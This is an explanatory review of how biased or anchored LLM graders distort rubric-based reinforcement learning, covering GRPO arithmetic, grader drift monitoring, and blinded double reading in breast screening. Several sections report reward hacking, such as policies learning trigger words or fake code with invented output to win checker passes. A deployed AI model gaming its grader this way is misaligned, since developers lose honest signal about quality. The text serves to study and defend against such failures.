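A biased score can change a policy only through the calculation that turns scores into training updates, which removes some biases completely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of the work's true quality, a bias that depends on the text, and random noise. Training goes wrong when it increases the bias instead of the quality. A bias therefore matters most when it differs between the responses that training compares.

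### Shifts that cancel and shifts that remain

GRPO favours responses that beat the average of their group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders and checkers, give the formula for how far a response does so, called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes four essays, A to D, that would score 4.2, 4.4, 3.7 and 3.9 on a fresh reading. The mean is 4.05 and the standard deviation 0.27, so B's advantage is 0.35/0.27, or +1.30. Now suppose every prompt includes a failing prior score, and the grader marks each essay down by 0.43, the average fall that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 on one summary. The mean also falls by 0.43, so every advantage stays the same.

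The result changes if the developer uses a pass mark, giving a reward of 1 for any score of at least 4.0 and 0 otherwise. A and B pass on a fresh reading. After the fall, the scores are 3.77, 3.97, 3.27 and 3.47, so all four rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Essay D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fresh reading | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
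| Advantage | +0.56 | +1.30 | −1.30 | −0.56 |
| Advantage after an equal fall of 0.43 | +0.56 | +1.30 | −1.30 | −0.56 |
| Pass-or-fail advantage on a fresh reading | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pass-or-fail advantage after an equal fall of 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior score, if the essays have different ones | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Score if the prior score has a weight of 0.27 | 4.04 | 3.86 | 3.73 | 3.39 |
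| Advantage from those scores | +1.20 | +0.45 | −0.11 | −1.54 |

An equal fall in all the scores can reverse the training signal, not just erase it. If B had deserved 4.6, it would have been the only essay still to pass, and A's advantage would have dropped from +1 to −0.58. Training would then have discouraged A, which should have passed. This problem doesn't arise in groups whose scores are all far from the pass mark.

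The last three rows of the table show what happens when the pull differs between essays. They use a weight of 0.27 because GPT-4.1's score for the same summary rose by that much for each extra point of prior score. B loses first place to A because B was revised from a weaker draft, and C, the worst of the four, is barely penalized. At the gate, A would pass and B would fail, although B is the better essay.

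If the developer forms a group from four revisions of one draft, the essays share a prior score. If each essay has its own first draft, the prior scores will usually differ. Averaging with a shared prior score shrinks the gaps between the four results in proportion, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the original advantages. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant of GRPO that skips this division. With that variant, the policy would take smaller steps in the same direction. Even a shared prior score could do harm if the grader reacts to it more strongly for some texts than for others, as several graders in the prior-score experiment did.

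Leniency can also remove the training signal that a rubric provides. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that late in one training run, all eight responses in 41.2% of groups earned full marks on the rubric. The rubric score could no longer be used to rank the responses in those groups, although other parts of the reward still could.

### When the reward is for improvement

Some developers reward a revision for improving on the previous draft, as *ProCrit* does. Suppose a first draft scores 3.8 and the revision deserves 4.2, a true gain of 0.4. The grader scores the first draft without any history, but its prompt for the revision includes that first score. If the grader then marks the revision down by 0.43, the revision scores 3.77 and the measured gain is −0.03.

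A developer who turned the two drafts into a preference pair would label the worse one as better. A loop that stops at the first failure to improve would discard the revision. In a GRPO group containing only revisions, however, every measured gain would be 0.43 too low, and the error would cancel as before. The error matters when a developer compares the gain with zero, or compares revisions with first drafts.

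The example also depends on how the grader reacts to the old score. The fall of 0.43 is an average over prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. If the trend on that summary holds, a prior score of 3.8 would lower the new score by less than 0.1. A grader that averages the two scores, with a weight of 0.27 on the old one, would record a gain of 0.29. Averaging shrinks every gain but can't turn one into a loss. Only a grader that marks work down because it has failed before, whatever the old score was, could do that. It is not yet known whether graders react to the size of an earlier score or only to its presence, and the answer determines whether they weaken a reward for improvement or reverse it.

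Even with a perfect grader, a policy rewarded for improvement can increase its reward by submitting a worse first draft. *ProCrit* also rewards the first draft, which should reduce that incentive.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

For pass-or-fail rewards, Gupta and Joshi measure the damage from random errors with

J = 1 − (share of bad work that passes) − (share of good work that fails).

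If errors are random, they shrink the difference in average reward between good and bad work from 1 to J. When the developer in the earlier example told a grader not to let weak work through, J fell only from 0.68 to 0.62, so stricter grading doesn't necessarily slow learning much. Passing bad work seems to harm training more than failing good work does. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained to write programs reached a final score of 20.8 when the grading had no errors. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were wrongful failures and 14.6 when most were wrongful passes.

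Errors do more harm when they depend on something the model being trained can control. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, adding known errors to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. The same happened when the checker failed correct answers written in a common mathematical format, because the models learned to avoid the format and then improved normally.

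Wrongful passes had worse effects. When the checker passed any answer close to the right one, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50 and learning stalled. When it passed any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the models began writing imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these results, because even a trigger that was rare at first could cause a collapse.

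By this reasoning, anchoring on failing scores and overcorrection should mostly delay learning, because they mostly lead the grader to fail good work. They could still change the policy's style. For example, a grader that wrongly failed every essay that conceded a point to the other side would teach the policy to stop conceding points.

Premature closure and over-revision are more dangerous if they lead the grader to pass bad work. A grader that rewards footnotes without opening the sources would train the policy to add footnotes whether or not the sources support the claims. Confident claims can also raise scores. *OPD Before RL* describes responses that earned high marks partly by claiming to be correct. When the grader had to quote supporting text for each content criterion and give no credit for bare claims, the mean score fell from 0.83.

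Using several graders only partly helps. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), a panel reduces the effect of each grader's individual bias, but the model trained on its scores still inherits any bias the graders share. Discarding responses the graders disagree on can also remove cases where one grader spotted a problem the others missed.

### Seven models as writers and graders

Alexander tested how much a grading loop improves work when the grader sees only the current version. Seven models each planned and wrote a data science project, including the code to download and analyse a dataset and a short paper on the results. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. The same models acted as graders, which made 49 pairs of writer and grader, and Alexander ran each pair three times. In each of three rounds,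 separate software ran the code and produced an execution report, then the grader applied a 26-item rubric.

Across the 147 runs, the average score rose from 59% to 76%. The first revision added about 13 points and the second about 5. Roughly a third of the rise came from fewer scores of zero, which graders had to give for certain faults, such as basing the paper on generated data. But scores fell in 18 runs after the first revision and in 35 after the second.

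To find out how much the feedback contributed, Alexander had the writers revise the same first submissions without a grader's comments or an execution report. Each writer also did the task three times in one long session with the same total allowance of time and tool calls. The table gives average scores from the six graders other than the writer.

| Writer | First submission | Two revisions without feedback | Two revisions with feedback | One long session |
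|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90% | 92% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77% | 78% | 87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 70% | 71% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14% | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 8% | 45% | 0% |
| All writers | 58% | 65% | 73% | 63% |

Scores averaged 8 points higher with feedback than with unaided revision, but much of that difference came from Haiku 4.5, which kept using generated data until a grader objected. Without Haiku 4.5, the averages were 78% with feedback and 74% without. Four writers came within three points of their feedback score in a single session, although each of those averages is based on only three submissions. For strong writers, most of the apparent benefit of being graded seems to come from the chance to do more work.

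An older benchmark found even less benefit from feedback. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had writers revise an answer nine times using a grader's critiques, and then had the grader pick the best of the ten versions. They compared the result with the writer's single most probable answer and with the grader's pick from ten separate answers. The six graders that could write critiques scored between 0.94 and 0.996, where a score below 1.0 means that revision did worse than at least one of these simpler methods. Those graders had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and were much weaker than Alexander's, so the benchmark is poor evidence about current graders.

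Alexander's graders had no earlier verdicts to anchor on, but their scores had several other faults. When a run's grader marked the same final submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average. About 51% of third-round score changes and 45% of second-round changes were smaller than the grader's own variation. This noise would be worse for a reward based on improvement, because the difference between two independently noisy scores has twice the variance of a single score.

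Models also gave their own final submissions about 9 points more, on average, than the other graders did. The difference ranged from 37 points more for Haiku 4.5 to 7 points less for Opus 5.5. The models that marked themselves generously tended to mark everyone generously, so the 9 points don't measure self-preference alone.

Haiku 4.5 gave full marks to 8 of the 21 first submissions it graded, and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 6 of 21, which left the writer with nothing to fix. Runs that began with full marks usually kept them. This looks like premature closure, but a lenient grader that had read everything carefully could have given the same scores.

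Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that averaged 95%. Only one lowered the average substantially. When the download script generated random numbers and described them as earthquake records, six graders gave the project zero and Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. The average stayed between 90% and 95% for each of the other six faults, which included a false headline result, tests that checked nothing and a wrongly named data source. These small drops don't prove that the graders missed every fault, because under the 108-point rubric they could deduct only a few points for some of them. But Haiku 4.5 gave full marks to all seven faulty copies, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to four.

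Fresh grading therefore prevents a grader from anchoring on an old score, but it doesn't make the grader accurate, consistent or thorough. The study can't show how much anchoring fresh grading prevented, because no grader saw a prior score. Marking the final submissions once more with the previous score in the prompt would test that, and should cost less than the $27.57 Alexander spent on having each run's grader mark the first and final submissions again.

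### High scores for damaged work

In Alexander's loop, graders other than the writer could confirm most of the rise in scores, but other studies have found scores that no longer reflect the work. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 421 coding problems. It compared the original model with two trained versions. One version's rewards came from running its programs against tests, and the other's came from a larger model that graded its programs without running them.

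In the first evaluation, only 0.42% of answers from the grader-trained version were invalid Python. In the second, 66.9% were invalid, nearly all because of an extra or mismatched closing bracket. Yet the larger model's score for this version fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. That score was the chance that the model would approve at least one of 32 answers to a problem, so a few good answers could keep it high even if many others were bad. The grader also approved 60.6% of the invalid answers, compared with 83.4% of the valid ones.

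With 128 attempts per problem, the grader scored the original and grader-trained versions only 0.7 points apart, while actual tests showed a gap of 15.9 points. With one attempt, the gap was 16.0 points by the grader's scores and 22.3 by the tests. GRPO rewards answers individually, so this grader would still have favoured the undamaged model, but a developer watching only the multiple-attempt score would have had almost no warning of the damage.

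The version trained on real tests, with 63.0% of its answers invalid, deteriorated almost as much as the version trained against a model grader, so the study doesn't show that training against the grader damaged the code. Both versions had produced valid code in the first evaluation. A fault in loading the trained versions could explain the change, but incomplete records prevented Fetanat from finding the cause. A basic syntax check would have revealed the damage without running any program.

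Two studies of rubric rewards give clearer evidence that training can raise scores while lowering quality. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a policy on medical consultations raised its coverage of the required content by 5 percentage points but lowered its appropriateness score by 28, to less than half its starting level. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. Incomplete rubrics were a large part of the problem, so a grader free of anchoring and premature closure could have produced the same result.

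### When writer and grader share a context

Scores can also diverge from quality within a single conversation, without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both revise and grade 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three human annotators then scored every version without seeing its history. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the grader's scores rose well above the annotators', which fell in the last round. Scores from a second copy of the grader, which saw only one essay at a time, stayed close to the annotators'.

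The revision history raised scores here, whereas a failing prior score lowered them in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. One plausible reason is that this history showed the writer following the grader's own advice. But the grader's access to history can't be the whole explanation. The gap between grader and annotators was statistically significant only when writer and grader saw the same number of past versions, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When the grader still saw three but the writer saw only one, the gap was not significant.

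Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads two copies of a model to misread the rubric in the same way. Each condition had only 23 essays, so a gap may exist even if it wasn't statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4, where human scores were still rising at the end.

Developers have since used this arrangement to produce training data, as in Refine-n-Judge. Cayir and colleagues report that GPT-4 preferred Refine-n-Judge's final answers to the best of ten separate attempts 98.4% of the time. GPT-4 made most of the quality comparisons in that study, so the results may reflect a preference shared by the reviser, the judge and GPT-4. If the judge overrated a revision in one conversation, training on it could teach the policy to keep producing similar answers.

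*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this kind of failure across training, choosing the best of several outputs, and revising prompts. None of the three is always the most vulnerable. The outcome depends partly on which of the grader's mistakes each method can reach, so a developer can't assume that a loop is safe just because it doesn't change the model's weights.

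### Telling a changed grader from a changed policy

A change in average scores during training may come from the policy, the grader, or both. A developer can separate the two effects by rescoring a saved set of old outputs. Suppose the average rises from 3.6 to 3.9 in a month when the provider updates the grader. If the updated grader gives last month's essays an average of 3.4 instead of 3.6, it has become stricter by 0.2, and the policy has improved by 0.5 rather than 0.3. This assumes that the grader has become stricter by the same amount on new and old essays.

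*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that one grader update moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of five such shifts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends choosing a response based on how the new grader scores old outputs. If all scores have moved by the same amount, the developer can correct for it. If the outputs' ranking has changed, the new grader has to rescore everything. If the new grader can no longer tell good work from bad, the developer shouldn't use it.

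Repeated checks eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) solves this with a test that stays valid however often the developer looks at it. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of outputs, which Li calls "anchors" (unrelated to anchoring bias). The current grader then rescores them repeatedly, mixed in with new work.

The test works like a series of bets that the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores has changed. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. If the grader hasn't changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. The grader could become stricter or more lenient on each of five criteria, so there are ten such bets, and the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%. A similar test checks for falling scores on new work. If both alarms sound, the test treats the grader as the cause unless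 the alarm from the fixed set comes much later than the other.

Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader of a simulated product. The test attributed the change in scores to the grader in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never to the product. This was a fairly easy case, because the new grader was more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores. A stricter prompt made a harder case, since it lowered scores on new work too. When Li allowed the fixed-set alarm to arrive up to 300 items late, the test correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second. A common rolling test raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

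These results required 200 fixed outputs and one repeat scoring for every five new items. With 50 outputs and one repeat for every 20 items, the test detected the new Gemini model in only 4 of 60 runs. In a simulation where the grader suddenly became harsher, the test with the smaller set wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs. Even with the larger set, the test took about 500 items to detect the new model, but that is only about two training steps at the 256 responses per step that Egashira and colleagues used.

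A fixed set can't detect every problem, because a grader that hasn't changed may still make more mistakes as the policy produces new kinds of output. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by having a stronger grader from another model family score the policy's current responses every 20 training steps. A constant bias in either grader wouldn't change the gap between their scores, so a rise in the training grader's scores while the stronger grader's fall suggests that the policy is exploiting the training grader.

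When the grader can see prior scores, any influence they have on its grades will change as the policy's first drafts improve and those scores rise, even if the grader stays the same. Scoring the old outputs again with their old prompts wouldn't reveal this change. The developer would have to score a sample of current revisions both with and without the history.

### From an anchored grader to a trained policy

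Nobody seems to have compared a policy trained with a grader that sees prior scores to one trained with fresh grading. The claim that anchoring harms a trained policy therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on experiments with other kinds of grader error.

The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found an advantage in having the grader give its verdict before its critique. They suggest this is because an early critique anchors the verdict. If that were the main reason, leaving out the critique should help about as much as moving it after the verdict. But leaving it out gave a higher average score than putting it first in eight settings, a lower one in seven and the same in one. Anchoring may explain part of the benefit, particularly for the weaker grader, but either asking for a critique afterwards also helps in some other way or the differences are partly noise.

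A direct test could borrow the method of Egashira and colleagues. Researchers would train two policies on a task that a program can grade perfectly, letting each policy revise every answer once. They would reward the first policy with the correct final score, and the second with that score shifted towards the first draft's score by a known amount. The second policy's reward would then depend partly on its first draft, so it might learn to write better first drafts and gain less from revising them. Repeating the comparison with a real model grader, with and without the prior score in its prompt, would show whether the pull that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured is strong enough to have the same effect.

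## Withholding earlier verdicts: blinding and independent second readings

A grader can't anchor on a prior score it never sees, so hiding the score prevents this without changing how the grader reasons. Radiologists identified the need for this decades ago. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, trace the idea to a 1967 monograph by Smith, who used the term "alliterative error" for cases where a later reader of an image repeats an earlier reader's mistake. Smith suggested that this happens because radiologists read the earlier report before forming their own opinion, and then tend to adopt its position.

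### Blinded readers in English breast screening

In English breast screening, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group arbitrates. Some centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, while others set the software to show only the word "Entered" in its place. Cooper and colleagues compared the two practices using records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. Second readers worked blind for 34.2% of the women.

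When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, unblinded second readers also recalled her 74.7% of the time, and blinded ones 69.8%. When the first reader did not recall her, the rates were almost identical (2.32% and 2.33%). Second readers therefore seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but not decisions against it. Perhaps a recall makes the second reader look harder for something suspicious, whereas a decision not to recall gives little information because it is made for about 95% of women.

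When a second reader copies the first reader's recall, the two agree and the case usually skips arbitration. Across all screenings, blinded second readers disagreed with 38.6% of the first reader's recalls and unblinded ones with 33.0%, so blinding sent about six more of every 100 such recalls to arbitration. After arbitration, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer when the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% otherwise. Blinding therefore meant about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women screened. It did not clearly change cancer detection, which was 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without.

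Each centre chose whether to blind its second readers, and only six of the 43 used a real mixture of both practices, so other differences between centres could explain part of the result. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), which copying can't explain because they decided first. It is somewhat reassuring that recalls fell by a similar amount in the six mixed centres. The evidence for copying is stronger than the evidence for fewer false alarms, because blinded second readers recalled fewer women only among those the first reader had recalled. If they had simply been more lenient, they should have recalled fewer women after both kinds of first decision.

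### How programmes settle disagreements

Cooper and colleagues summarise an earlier Dutch comparison from a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. The same Dutch team later estimated how arbitration would have changed the results by retrospectively assigning a third reader to decide each disagreement. The table shows how the results changed from unblinded to blinded reading.

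| | Dutch, all disagreements recalled | Dutch, arbitration added afterwards | English, with arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2.9% → 3.3% | 2.3% → 2.2% | 4.2% → 4.0% |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 76% → 83% | 73% → 76% | 82.6% → 82.4% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | no clear difference | 27.5% → 31.2% | 20.6% → 22.1% |

When the Dutch programme recalled on every disagreement, blinding caught more cancers and caused more false alarms. Ultrasound-guided biopsies that found nothing malignant rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screenings, and X-ray-guided ones from 4.7 to 5.9. With arbitration, blinding slightly reduced recalls. Nobody directly tested whether the differences in the middle column were larger than chance would produce, but the pattern makes sense because blinding produces more disagreements, and the rule for settling them determines whether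 they become extra recalls or extra chances to cancel a false alarm. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that arbitration procedures vary substantially, so the results may not transfer easily from one programme to another.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured what a blinded second reader adds when every disagreement leads to a recall. Among 99,013 Dutch screenings, the first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reader therefore raised about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first reader. The invasive cancers that only the second reader caught were more often of the lowest grade (59% compared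 with 40%), and some of those might never have harmed the patient.

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), a later Scottish study, suggests that second readers defer to more experienced first readers. The second reader began blind but could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Across 83,265 screenings, second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. Deferring to a better judge can be sensible, and the pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers. But the study covered only 11 readers at one service and had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings, and de Vries and colleagues could not tell who had looked at the first opinion. Pairs that disagreed more also sent more cases to the arbiter. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is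 perfect, a pair at 0.4 sent about 36 more cases per 1,000 than a pair at 0.8.

### A second grader and an arbiter

A model grader that grades fresh, without seeing earlier verdicts, is like a blinded reader. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance experiment, GPT-4.1 caught about twice as many of a smaller model's mistakes when it couldn't see that model's labels. But the benefit again depends on how disagreements are resolved. Working blind, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the smaller model on 128 of 441 messages. GPT-4.1 was right on 48 of these, the smaller model was right on 52, and both were wrong on 28.

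Exposing more mistakes is useful only if someone can tell which verdict is wrong. If GPT-4.1 always overrules the smaller model, accuracy falls from 49.7% to 48.8%. An arbiter that picked the right label in 75 of the 100 disagreements where one model was right would raise accuracy to 54.9%, and one that chose at random would get 49.2%.

Developers who have no better judge can still combine graders' verdicts using a fixed rule. Suppose each grader rejects 84% of faulty essays and 16% of sound ones, and the graders err independently.

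| Rule | Faulty essays rejected | Sound essays rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One grader decides | 84% | 16% |
| Reject if either of two graders rejects | 97% | 29% |
| Reject only if both reject | 71% | 3% |
| A third, equally good grader settles disagreements | 93% | 7% |

If one grader's rejection is enough to reject an essay, the system works like the Dutch rule and would overcorrect. Requiring both graders to reject it lets more bad work through. Only arbitration improves both figures, and the third grader has to read just 27% of the essays. It should read them without seeing the first two graders' verdicts, or it could repeat one of their mistakes.

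### Graders that share mistakes

Blinding removes only the dependence that comes from seeing another verdict. Two graders that learned from similar data can misread an essay in the same way without any contact. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

and the chance that the second is right when the first is wrong is (1 − p)(1 − ρ). For n graders with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent graders is

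n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). By the formula, those three judges are equivalent to 1.41 independent ones.

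*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps between real and simulated panels. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since people disagreed about many of the sentences.

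The next table applies these correlations to a second grader, assuming that each grader is wrong about 16% of essays.

| Correlation of errors | Example | Independent graders that two are worth | First grader's mistakes that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent graders | 2.00 | 84% |
| 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues' ten open judges | 1.65 | 66% |
| 0.39 | Kohli's nine judges | 1.44 | 51% |
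| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.28 | 37% |
| 0.90 | Near-copies (an assumed value) | 1.05 | 8% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second grader costs as much to run as the first but correctly grades little more than a third of the cases the first gets wrong. The two graders agree on the remaining mistakes, so those never reach an arbiter.

The figure is even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from other questions, and surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

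Two copies of one model make a particularly weak pair of graders. Hossain and colleagues trained two graders from the same model, changing only the random seed. The two graders' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in that set, and adding the second copy raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11. Two calls to an identical model would presumably produce even more similar errors.

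Repeated calls can still remove mistakes that vary from run to run. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models a clinician's reasoning that included harmful next steps, and ran each case 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. A majority vote would therefore have removed most of the fatal suggestions that the models repeated, along with some useful ones.

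Evidence is mixed on whether the second grader should come from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

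Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, about 0.07, between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models were much less accurate, so the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder set, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A developer would have to test candidate pairs on work with known verdicts to measure how often each grader is wrong and how often both are wrong together.

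### Whether the physician or the AI goes first

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised whether physicians saw an AI's analysis of written cases before or after forming their own opinion. The researchers used a version of GPT-4 that they had set up to work alongside clinicians. In the published results from 70 US physicians, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after revising their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

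This seems to count against forming an opinion first, but the AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided physicians, so moving towards its answers usually helped. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from images before or after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, adds that physicians deferred especially strongly when the suggestion came first with an explanation written by a language model.

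Seeing a good adviser's answer first may therefore raise average accuracy while making the adviser's mistakes harder to catch. Showing a strong grader's verdict to a weaker one may do no harm if a developer wants only the best single score, but a second grader meant to catch the first one's errors should score the work before seeing the first verdict.

The physicians also swayed the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial. Physicians in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the conversation along with the case, and the AI was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering them. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared 48% of the time in the AI list that was meant to be independent. When the researchers compared the same physicians' diagnoses with lists the AI had written without seeing them, the figure was 3%. The check was not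 planned in advance and covered only 58 encounters and two of the six cases, but the gap is large.

Lopez and colleagues found the same influence in newer models. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases and told the models to do their own analysis. A clinician's list that left out the right diagnosis made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. An expert's list that contained the right diagnosis raised inclusion by 20.4 points, though some of that was copying. Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians who use easily swayed models to get the model's diagnoses before entering their own.

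When the misleading list began with the clinician admitting low confidence, GPT-5 recovered the 10.4 points it had otherwise lost, and it still benefited from expert lists. Labeling an earlier opinion with its reliability may therefore partly substitute for hiding it. But the label has to be accurate, and developers rarely know how reliable an old score is.

Letting the two sides argue is a poor replacement for arbitration. When Lopez and colleagues had a clinician argue for the right diagnosis, GPT-4o always gave up its wrong one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up right diagnoses only 6% to 7% of the time, but it gave up wrong ones just 27% of the time or so. The outcome of an argument would therefore depend heavily on which model was grading.

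### Keeping the history away from the score

A fresh grader can't tell whether a fault is new or has come back. Suppose the essay gains its missing citations in the second draft and loses them in the third. A careful fresh grader will fail the third draft for lack of evidence, but it can't tell the writer to restore the citations from the second. It may also judge an unchanged paragraph differently each time, as the noisy scores in Alexander's revision loop suggest, and lead the writer to make changes and then undo them.

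Fresh grading also loses the steadier estimate that a genuine earlier score can provide, but software can recover it by storing both scores and averaging them outside the prompt.

A developer can handle returning faults similarly, by scoring first and comparing afterwards. The grader scores the new draft alone, and the software stores the result. A separate call then receives both drafts and the old list of faults, and reports which faults the writer has fixed and which remain or have returned. This second call can't change the score, but if it contradicts the first, the software sends the draft to an arbiter. This method needs at least one more call per draft.

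Everett and colleagues' system roughly followed this plan of separate analyses and then a comparison. When the physician answered first, however, that answer was already in the conversation when the AI began its analysis, and an instruction to ignore it wasn't enough. In 10% of these cases, the AI also left out the comparison. Software should therefore withhold the earlier verdict until the new score is final, and check that both the separate analysis and the comparison have taken place.

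A simpler design gives the grader the old list of faults without the score, so that it can check the repairs in a single call. Indirect evidence suggests that this would remove part of the bias. In the compliance experiment, the word "revision" alone did not reduce the number of mistakes GPT-4.1 caught, so the wrong label seems to have caused the drop. But a list of faults reveals more than the word "revision" does, since a long list implies a failing score. It may also draw the grader's attention away from the rest of the essay, as the clinicians' lists drew the models towards certain diagnoses.

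To test this, a developcould have a grader score the same revised essays with no history, with the fault list, and with both the list and the old score, and compare each set of scores with human marks. Some of the lists should include a fault that the essay never had. A grader that reports this fault has made an alliterative error.

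## Reflection, warnings, checklists and knowledge

Instead of hiding an earlier verdict, a developer can try to change how the grader reasons. Hiding the verdict doesn't make the grader check its sources, and some graders can't work without the history. Medical educators have tried to change how physicians reason by having them argue against their own first diagnosis, teaching them about bias, giving them checklists and drilling them on diseases that look alike.

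### Arguing against a first diagnosis

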